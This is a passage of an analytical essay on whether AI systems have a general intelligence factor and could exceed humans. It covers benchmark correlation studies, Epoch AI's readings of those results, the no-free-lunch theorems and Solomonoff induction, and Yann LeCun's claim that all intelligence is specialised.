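Correlations like these can be misleading because AI models improve so quickly. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, if a table includes GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, the newer model will score higher on almost any test. Two such tests will then seem to agree, even if they would rank models from any single year quite differently. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

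Krakauer tried to remove the effect. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. But the leftover scores correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. (The formula above gives the same figure for five tests with a correlation of 0.71.) So models that do better than expected for their release date on one benchmark tend to do better than expected on the others.

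The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those from after September 2024. Krakauer thinks the share fell because laboratories had all relied on larger networks and more data, and then began to specialise. This may be right, but the three figures come from only eight, seven and four models respectively. Four models are too few for parallel analysis, which did not support a second factor in any of the larger groups. The later models also scored close to full marks on some of the tests, so there was little real variation in those scores to correlate.

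Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer infers that abilities trade off against one another beneath the general factor. But the subtraction alone would produce a result like this. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five leftover scores add up to roughly zero. Five such quantities have an average correlation of about −0.25 if they vary by similar amounts, whether or not there are any trade-offs. The groupings are more informative, since competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

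Model size may explain much of the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in model scores is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Human test-takers have no equivalent of this number, so methods borrowed from psychology leave it out and its effect is mistaken for an ability. Kearns instead treats size as affecting several separate capabilities. This gave better predictions on benchmarks it had not used than an approach that extracts capabilities from the scores and ignores measurement error.

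If Kearns is right, the general factor isn't a mental faculty and shouldn't be called the machine's *g*. But this gives little support to the many-dimensions objection. Kelly's argument depends on some abilities improving while others lag, so a change that improves nearly all of them at once counts against it, even if that change is only an increase in size.

### Epoch's "deep" and "contingent" readings

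Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all the abilities involved.

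The history of AI has examples that seem to fit each reading. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, which learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't automatically produce models that were outstanding at mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data better evidence, but notes that training on such data might still improve performance on other tasks.

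People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can easily fit the same test scores to their own views. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes "realists", who believe in one universal capacity, from "pluralists", who believe in many capacities with no common measure. When larger models do better on many tests, realists see convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists see separate improvements.

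Epoch AI's version of the question is easier to test. Researchers can take a benchmark for something unusual, which developers haven't trained their models to do, and check whether the scores follow the general factor. They should in the deep world, but there is no reason to expect it in the contingent world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model.

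Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of figures, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, which fits the deep reading. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09), though they did correlate with scores on a set of abstract visual puzzles. Ten models are a small sample, and all three tests are well known, so developers could have trained their models for them. The results suggest that much of a model's ability carries over from one task to another, but not all of it.

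The difference between the two readings matters most for tasks no model has been prepared for. If the contingent reading is right, an AI might do badly at these despite excellent benchmark scores, but it could still exceed people in every domain developers paid for. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to training models on everything, but under the contingent reading progress would continue only as long as the money did. This reading is also little comfort if the abilities that would give AI a decisive advantage, such as designing technology, are ones companies are keen to buy.

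### What happens when people are added

All of these analyses compare models with other models, so they can't show whether AI is ahead of people. Suppose a human scores 5 in each of three domains, and three successive models have the following scores.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First model | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Second model | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Third model | 7 | 10 | 3 |

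The models' scores in the three domains are perfectly correlated, so one component accounts for all the variation among them. Yet the third model is still ahead of the human in two domains and well behind in the other. Machines can therefore have a perfect general factor among themselves and an uneven profile compared with people. The general factor does matter for predicting later models. If each new model continued to gain a point in the third domain, the sixth would score 6 there and dominate the human.

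Real data on people and models show such a mismatch. Most people get nearly everything right on certain visual puzzles but do little better than guess on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many models show the opposite pattern. If one number represents each test-taker's ability, a higher number has to mean a better expected score on both tests, so no single scale can rank people and these models correctly on both.

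In September 2026, a team published an extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index that rates each test-taker on four abilities. The test-takers include AI models and groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights for how much it draws on each ability. The extension multiplies the abilities by the weights, adds them up and compares the total with the difficulty. An S-shaped curve then turns the result into an expected score, with allowance for lucky guesses. The team used software to find the abilities, weights and difficulties that best fitted the known scores, and named each ability after the benchmarks most closely tied to it.

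| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Models compared with people, late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, advanced mathematics | Above every human group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
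| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and general knowledge | Behind people, but nobody had tested the newest models |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did, which counts against the single-scale view when the ranking includes people. This result doesn't show that there are exactly four abilities, and it gives little support to the idea that people have a permanent lead. If recent trends continued, the best models would match domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass committees of experts in agentic capabilities by mid-2027.

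AI models have outscored human experts on some science tests. On GPQA's hardest set of questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts scored 81.2%. On a chemistry test, a model scored 81% and chemists scored 43%. These tests reward broad knowledge of a field, while a human chemist may know one part of it well, so a higher score doesn't by itself mean that a model is better at chemical research.

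The index has serious weaknesses. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, an average of about six per test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. To get consistent results, the team had to assume that new models usually improve on their predecessors, and that certain human groups, such as domain experts, are at least as good on every axis as others, such as skilled generalists. Some critics of the single scale would want evidence for the second assumption.

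Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence but were about to overtake every human group on the agentic axis. The finding that one scale is not enough is much more certain than any of the dates.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a single test. In the box-searching task, a player has to find hidden tokens without reopening boxes that can't contain one. The eleven people tested had trouble remembering their moves. They averaged 0.90 out of 1 without a record of the moves and 0.98 with one. The models always had the record but had trouble using the information in front of them. Several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures, and GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text.

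For eight of the ten models, scores across the study's tests and difficulty levels were either unrelated to people's scores or tended to be higher where people's were lower. The pattern of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models, matched a typical person's about as closely as one person's matched another's. This is weak evidence, since the models date from 2025 and the human sample was tiny, but it fits the idea that some of the strangeness of AI disappears as models improve.

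### Uneven performance in late 2026

The failures had not disappeared by November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. (The first author is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not the Kevin Kelly who wrote the essay.) In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, to test whether a model that answers one correctly can also answer the others.

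The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is unavoidable, because four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

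These figures don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The results do confirm that weak spots exist, and a critic can fairly cite them as evidence that current AI does not dominate people. But the best models already answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so the weakness is now mostly in reliability, and errors such as miscounting steaming mugs are unlikely to decide a contest for power.

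Long pieces of paid work are a more relevant test of that. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that these newer models helped its engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Anthropic chose these examples, so they don't show how often the models fail at such work and can't be compared with the 2.5%. But they do include designing technology, an ability that could matter in a contest for power.

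## The objection from the no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics think the no-free-lunch theorems prove that general intelligence is impossible, which would be a stronger objection than the uneven test scores of current machines. According to these theorems, all methods of learning or searching perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, used the result in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He writes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded.

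In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, use the theorem against definitions of AGI. They argue that definitions "that claim true generality fall prey" to it, so a definition that covers everything computable, as Legg and Hutter's does, sets a goal that nothing could reach. They restate this as an argument from finite resources, which is a separate point. They want the field to aim for machines that can learn to beat humans at anything humans do, and they don't conclude that people will stay ahead.

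### What the theorems prove

The theorem about learning comes from the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). It has the following conditions:

- There are finitely many possible inputs and finitely many possible labels. A target function gives the correct label for each input.
- The learner sees labels for some of the inputs, which make up the training set, and has to guess the rest. Any rule for turning a training set into guesses counts as a learner.
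- The training labels may contain random errors, but they can't depend on the correct labels of inputs outside the training set.
- Only guesses about inputs outside the training set count. Wolpert calls the resulting error rate "off-training-set error", and it gives a learner no credit for memorising.
- All wrong guesses are equally bad.
- Every possible target function has the same weight in the average.

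Under these conditions, all learners have the same average error. With two labels, that average is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved a similar theorem about search. A search algorithm looks for a good point in a finite set, and can learn a point's value only by trying it. Suppose it never tries the same point twice, we judge it only by the sequence of values it finds, and every way of assigning values to points has equal weight. Then any two algorithms do equally well on average after any given number of tries. An algorithm that moves towards higher values finds a high one no sooner, on average, than an algorithm that moves away from them. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the ban on repeats plays the same role as ignoring the training set in the theorem about learning.

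The condition about wrong guesses also matters, because some learners are better than others if, for example, the penalty is the square of the error (Wolpert 1995). If the correct label is either 0 or 1 and can't be predicted, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every time, whereas a learner that answers only 0 or 1 is wrong half the time and averages 0.5.

### A proof with three inputs

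Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and each has the label 0 or 1. This gives eight possible target functions, which we can write as 000, 001, 010 and so on. The learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C.

If the learner sees the labels 1 and 1, the target function must be 110 or 111. Whatever it guesses for C, it will be right for one of these and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three pairs of labels, because each leaves two possible functions that differ only on C. Every learner is therefore right for exactly four of the eight functions, or 50%.

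*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by the same kind of counting. If there are *n* inputs and *k* labels, and the learner has seen the labels of *m* inputs, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the training set. For any unseen input, an equal number of these functions assign each of the *k* labels, so the training set doesn't indicate which label is correct.

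Now suppose that the two constant functions, 000 and 111, have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. The weights still add up to 1.

| Labels of A and B | Weight if C is 0 | Weight if C is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Consider a learner that repeats the label if A and B agree, and otherwise guesses at random. A and B agree with probability 2/3, and when they do, repeating the label is right three times out of four. When they disagree, any guess is right half the time. The learner's average accuracy is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A learner that instead predicts the opposite label when A and B agree has an average accuracy of 1/3.

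A modest preference for constant functions is therefore enough to make one learner twice as accurate as another. If that preference is mistaken and all eight functions are equally likely, the repeating learner still scores 50%, like every other learner. It does worse than chance only in a world where patterns tend to break.

### The argument would rule out human intelligence too

The theorems apply to any learner, including a person. Averaged over all eight functions, a Nobel laureate would guess the label of C no better than a program that always answers 0. If this showed that machines can't be intelligent, it would also show that people can't be. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* makes this point and concludes that, because human intelligence works in the real world, no theorem can rule out a machine that works at least as well.

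Chollet could accept part of this reply, since he thinks human intelligence is specialised too, in "the problem of being human". The reply doesn't refute someone who refuses to call any mind general, but that person's objection no longer distinguishes people from machines. The second-species argument requires only a machine that is better than people at the sort of thing people do, whether or not we call its intelligence "general".

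### Real problems have structure

The theorems give equal weight to every possible world, so a world in which the sun rises every morning gets no more weight than any one of the vast number of worlds in which it comes and goes at random. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a similar example in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If the sky has been blue for 1,000 years, equal weights imply that it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

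They describe what such worlds lack in terms of **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula are based on the same measure. A million 1s in a row have very low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list can produce them. Switching to another programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is.

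Very few strings are compressible. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs that are at least 11 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can have such a program. An average that weights all strings equally is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, on which nobody could do better than chance.

Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights with the Solomonoff prior, which gives each string the probability that a universal computer would output it if the computer's program were chosen by coin tosses. Each extra bit halves the chance of hitting on a given program, so strings with short programs get most of the weight. They proved that, with these weights, some learner does better than chance once there are enough inputs. As in the three-input example, the learner guesses 1 again if every label so far has been 1, and the constant function has enough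 weight to raise the average above chance.

They call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only some improvement over 50%. But it refutes the claim that no learner can beat chance unless someone tailors it to a particular field.

#### Experiments on data and neural networks

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) investigated the empirical questions of whether real data are compressible and whether actual AI systems prefer simple patterns.

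Goldblum and colleagues first tried to compress the labels in various datasets. Listing the labels directly takes one bit each if there are two classes, or about 3.3 bits each if there are ten. A trained neural network can shorten the list by assigning a probability to each possible label, which lets a standard coding method use fewer bits for likely labels and more for unlikely ones. To keep the comparison fair, they added the bits needed to describe the network and the decoding program. For most of their tabular datasets, and for two well-known image datasets, the total was still much smaller than the direct list. This would be extraordinarily unlikely if the labels were random.

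In another experiment, they used a type of network designed for images on data unrelated to images. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained small vision networks to predict the labels. The networks did well, even though neighbouring pixels had no particular connection.

Goldblum and colleagues explain this by the networks' preference for simple solutions. If a network compresses to *K* bits and has learned from *n* examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source exceeds its error rate in training by at most

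√((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the limit is about 6 percentage points for a network that compresses to 1,000 bits. For one that needs 100,000 bits, it is 59 points, which is useless as a guarantee. The vision networks compressed so well that limits of this kind accounted for most of their success on the tabular data.

Language models also favour simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple ones more strongly. A model might learn this preference from human text, so they also tested untrained copies of GPT-2 with random settings. These too were far more likely to produce simple sequences of 0s and 1s than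 complex ones, so part of the preference comes from the design of the network.

These experiments have their own bias, because people collect datasets when they expect to find something predictable in them. But this bias hardly weakens claims about superintelligence, which concern the domains that people care about.

#### Why search needs its own kind of structure

Structure that helps with prediction doesn't always help with search. Under the weights in the table above, trying B before C doesn't help someone find a 1, because the weights depend only on the number of 1s, not their positions. Streeter's *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (2003) proved that the search theorem holds exactly when, whatever the searcher has found so far, all untried points have the same chance of having any given value. The theorem fails if functions with shorter descriptions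 are more probable. It also fails for any equally weighted set of functions that doesn't include every rearrangement of its members. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the overwhelming majority of sets are of this kind.

Streeter uses an example to show how unusual real search problems are. Suppose an engineer describes each candidate design in 500 bytes and gives it a 4-byte score. A complete table of scores would take 2^4005 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, a program of perhaps tens of megabytes calculates the score. Almost none of the functions the theorem averages over can be compressed that much.

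### Yudkowsky's ladder of predictors

If some problems are more common than others in the real world, some learners can be more general than others. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky illustrates this with methods for predicting a series of heads and tails.

| Method | What it can predict | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Always give heads a 73% chance | A coin with exactly that bias | A coin with any other bias |
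| Laplace's rule of succession | A coin with any fixed bias, after some tosses | Patterns such as HTHTHT |
| A human | Patterns such as HTTHTT, and many others | Patterns too intricate for people to notice |
| Solomonoff induction | Any sequence that a short program can generate | Sequences with no short program |

Laplace's rule assumes that the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After two heads and no tails this is 3/4, the same as in the three-input example, because Laplace's assumption leads to the weights used there.

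A predictor can be made more general with little loss of accuracy. A common way to score a predictor is to give it a penalty of log₂(1/*p*) bits when it assigned probability *p* to what actually happened, so a 50% prediction adds 1 bit and a correct prediction made with certainty adds none. Over 1,000 tosses of a coin, Laplace's rule gets a penalty at most about 10 bits larger than that of a method that knew the coin's true bias from the start, whatever that bias is.

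**Solomonoff induction** extends the idea to all patterns that a computer can produce. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Treat every program for some universal computer as a hypothesis about the sequence. A program that is *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*).
2. Discard each program whose output conflicts with the symbols seen so far.
3. Predict the next symbol by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that output each possibility.

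Ebtekar and colleagues show why a weighted mixture of predictors works so well. It always gives the data at least as much probability as any one member does, multiplied by that member's weight. If the member has a weight of 2^(−*L*), the mixture's total log loss is therefore at most *L* bits greater than the member's. So even over a billion predictions, Solomonoff induction's total loss would be at most 1,000 bits greater than that of a specialist whose program is 1,000 bits long.

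No computer can run Solomonoff induction, since there is no general way to find out whether a program will ever produce its next symbol. But its place on Yudkowsky's ladder still shows that humans are not at the top. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of pi. Most people would see only random 0s and 1s, but Solomonoff induction would eventually predict them almost perfectly. The ladder doesn't establish how general a real machine could become, and predicting coin sequences is very different from running a company. But it does give "more general" a sensible meaning that the theorems don't undermine.

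### Wolpert's rejoinder

Wolpert thinks critics often misunderstand the theorems. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021), he denies that the theorems assume all target functions are equally likely. If we average over all possible ways of weighting the functions, instead of over the functions themselves, all learners again perform equally well. Simply pointing out that target functions aren't equally likely in the real world therefore gives us no reason to prefer one learner to another.

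The three-input example shows what he means. If 001 and 110 have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six functions 1/12 each, the world is as far from uniform as the earlier one, but now the learner that repeats averages 1/3 and the one that switches averages 2/3. Every set of weights that favors repeating has a mirror image that favors switching.

Wolpert extends the point to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners. Researchers hold back some of their data, test each learner on it, and choose the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one that does worst. As many ways of weighting the possible worlds favour anti-cross-validation as favour cross-validation.

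A preference for simplicity seems to break the tie. "The sky is blue every day" has a shorter description than "the sky is blue for 1,000 years and then turns green", because the second has to include the date of the change. Specifying one day out of 365,000 takes about 18 bits, and each bit halves the weight given to that prediction. However, Ebtekar and colleagues ask Goldblum and colleagues which language the complexity is measured in. In a language built around the date of the change, the second prediction could have the shorter description.

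We might answer that our usual idea of simplicity has worked well so far. Ebtekar and colleagues reply with a "meta-no-free-lunch" theorem. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, then success on past problems is no evidence about the next one, just as the labels of A and B are no evidence about the label of C.

Evolution can't solve this problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an enormous population of creatures, each born with a fixed table of responses to the numbers 0 to 18. Each day a number comes up, and only the creatures that respond with the same number survive. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. All the survivors have responded correctly three times, but if the original tables were completely random, only one survivor in 19 will get the fourth number right. Selection produces good learners only if simple rules were more common than others from the start.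 Ebtekar and colleagues think this is true of real chemistry.

Their own solution is to give up on absolute simplicity and favour whatever is easiest to reach from the information one already has. They prove that a version of Solomonoff induction with access to all that information can do substantially worse than a rival only if the rival's program already contains extra information about the data. This doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

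Wolpert is right that logic alone can't show which learners suit our world. David Hume made much the same point about induction in the eighteenth century. But this point doesn't help critics of superintelligence, because any reason to trust human learning, such as its past success, is also a reason to trust a machine that learns in a similar way. Without such reasons, we can't predict anything about the future, including whether people will stay ahead of machines.

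Wolpert also objects more specifically to weights like Laplace's, which the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has defended. Physicists have had great success treating every arrangement of a system's particles as equally likely, and Wolpert cites thousands of experiments that support this, so equal weights do sometimes fit reality. Neither people nor machines can predict whether a particular atom in such a system points up or down, but physicists can predict the average very accurately, because in nearly all arrangements about half the atoms point each way.

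### What happens to the Legg-Hutter measure

Goldfeder and colleagues are wrong to suggest that the theorem defeats Legg and Hutter's definition. The theorem requires all environments to have equal weight, whereas Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. An agent also doesn't have to do well everywhere to score higher than another, as the example with two environments showed.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how much an agent's score depends on the weights given to environments. He considers a finite version of the measure, in which each environment has a limited number of internal states and never returns to a state it has left. If all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is because, as in the three-input example, each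 environment that gives a high reward after a certain action has a counterpart that differs only in giving a low one.

Hibbard points out that the physical universe satisfies the ban on returning to an earlier state, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere, so the ban is less artificial than it may look. He concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments where the past helps predict the future.

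Favouring simple environments isn't enough by itself, because the reference machine determines what counts as simple. Hibbard proves that for any environment, some reference machine gives it a weight of 1/2 and all the others together almost none. (The weights don't have to add up to 1.) If that environment were chess, Deep Blue could outrank every human. To prevent this, he suggests describing environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, which would make them more like the physical world.

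### The need for an inductive bias

Every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer some patterns to others before it sees any data. Without one, the labels of examples it has seen would not help it label new ones. No bias is best in all possible worlds, so no machine can outperform every rival on every conceivable problem.

Leike and Hutter's theorem about dominance showed that this remains true even if we consider only worlds that a computer could simulate. For example, for any predictor that runs on a computer, a second program can compute the predictor's next prediction and then output the opposite. If human brains are computable, some sequences would defeat our predictions in the same way.

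None of the three readings of "exceeds humans" requires success in all possible worlds. The theorems have the least bearing on decisive advantage, because they compare methods that work separately on the same set of problems, while competitors for power act against each other. Wolpert notes that the theorems don't hold for co-evolution, where competitors adapt to one another. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, which he wrote with Macready, shows that some methods have an overall advantage in that setting.

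A single system can try many specialised learners and keep whichever does best on held-back data, so the theorems also don't imply that engineers must build a separate system for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even if the system chose from 100 million learners and tested them on only 20,000 examples, there would be a more than 99% chance that the winner's error rate on new data was within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. They think the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to design learners.

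How specific the bias must be is an empirical question, and broad biases have worked well so far. Image-recognition researchers once designed by hand the features their programs looked for. Those programs were overtaken by networks with only a few general assumptions about images built in, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have even fewer built-in assumptions and have since replaced many of the image networks. Much the same transformer design now handles text, pictures and tables.

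## Yann LeCun's objection that all intelligence is specialized

Many people call today's AI systems general because one design can handle so many kinds of data. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to using the word for either machines or people. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argues that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised.

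Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis calls a system general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models are general because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning.

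Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues answered in February 2026, in the paper that applied the no-free-lunch theorem to definitions of AGI. They deny that people are general in either sense. They argue that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

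We learn little about intelligence from either argument. Hassabis's standard is very easy to meet, since even a 1980s home computer would be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory. The standard in the reply is impossible to meet. Suppose a problem consists of giving the right yes-or-no answer for every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts. There are 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and therefore 2^(1.1 quadrillion) different problems. A device with a trillion bits of memory has only 2^(1 trillion) possible states, so it could store the solutions to almost none of them. Every brain and machine has the same limitation, so this standard can't distinguish between them.

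Hassabis's better argument was that people invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The ability to reach goals in environments quite unlike the ones they evolved in is good evidence that people have general intelligence. LeCun doesn't deny these achievements. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that "it's the word *general*" he disagrees with. He has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because it involves no assumption about human intelligence.

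### Why Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess

Goldfeder and colleagues think two reasons for calling people general are circular, because both rely on human abilities to decide what counts as general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move around, reason abstractly and make sense of what they see. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Evolution prepared us for tasks that mattered to our survival. This would explain Moravec's paradox, which is that computers have had much more trouble with walking, which is easy for us, than with chess, which is hard for us.

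Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun said in the interview that a $30 gadget can beat humans, and he explained on the podcast that people don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

The ratings support them. Chess.com's *Abdusattorov Bounces Back In January 2026 FIDE Ratings* (2026) puts Carlsen first in the world with 2840 points. In May 2026 the program Stockfish 17.1 had 3792 points on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), which rates chess programs. Under the Elo system that chess uses, a player whose rating is *d* points lower than an opponent's should expect to score

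1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. The gap of 952 points gives 0.004, or about 4 points from 1,000 games. This is only a rough guide, because the programs earned their ratings in fast games against one another, and Carlsen earned his in slow games against people.

But a low level of skill is different from a narrow range of skills. Evolution did not prepare Carlsen for chess, yet he learned it, and he could have learned law or carpentry instead. The example is also an odd one to use against superintelligence, because it shows that a machine can far surpass the best human on at least one task that people long treated as a test of intelligence. The harder question is whether one machine could be that far ahead at many tasks.

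### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy will do better by learning a few tasks than by dividing its energy among infinitely many, since each task would then get almost nothing. Nobody needs a machine that does infinitely many things, but a weaker version of the argument applies to any list of tasks, because the energy a system uses on one task isn't available for the others.

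Whether this matters depends on how much training on one task helps or harms performance on the others. Suppose ten specialists each get 100 units of training on a different task and reach a level of 100. A general system gets the same total of 1,000 units, divided equally among the ten tasks. For each task, it has 100 units of direct training and 900 units of training on the other tasks. If each of those 900 units adds half a point, the general system reaches 550 on every task, far above the specialists. If they add nothing, it matches the specialists at 100. If each subtracts a twentieth of a point, it reaches only 55.

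Goldfeder and colleagues are right in the sense that a specialist given all 1,000 units would reach 1,000 and win at its own task in all three cases. In practice, one task may not have enough data to use that much training. LeCun gives this as a reason to train a generic model on data from many sources and then adjust it for a particular experiment that has produced little data.

The third case, in which tasks get in each other's way, is called **negative transfer**. It can happen because tasks compete for the limited capacity of a network, or because they require opposite changes to it. Training works by small steps. For each task, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the error on that task would rise if each of the network's parameters increased. It then moves the parameters the other way. If the gradients for two tasks are *g*₁ and *g*₂, and the computer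 takes a small step of size η against their sum, the error on the first task changes by about

−η × (*g*₁·*g*₁ + *g*₁·*g*₂)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−2, 1), the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1, so the error on the first task goes up. A step that is good for the two tasks together has made the system worse at one of them.

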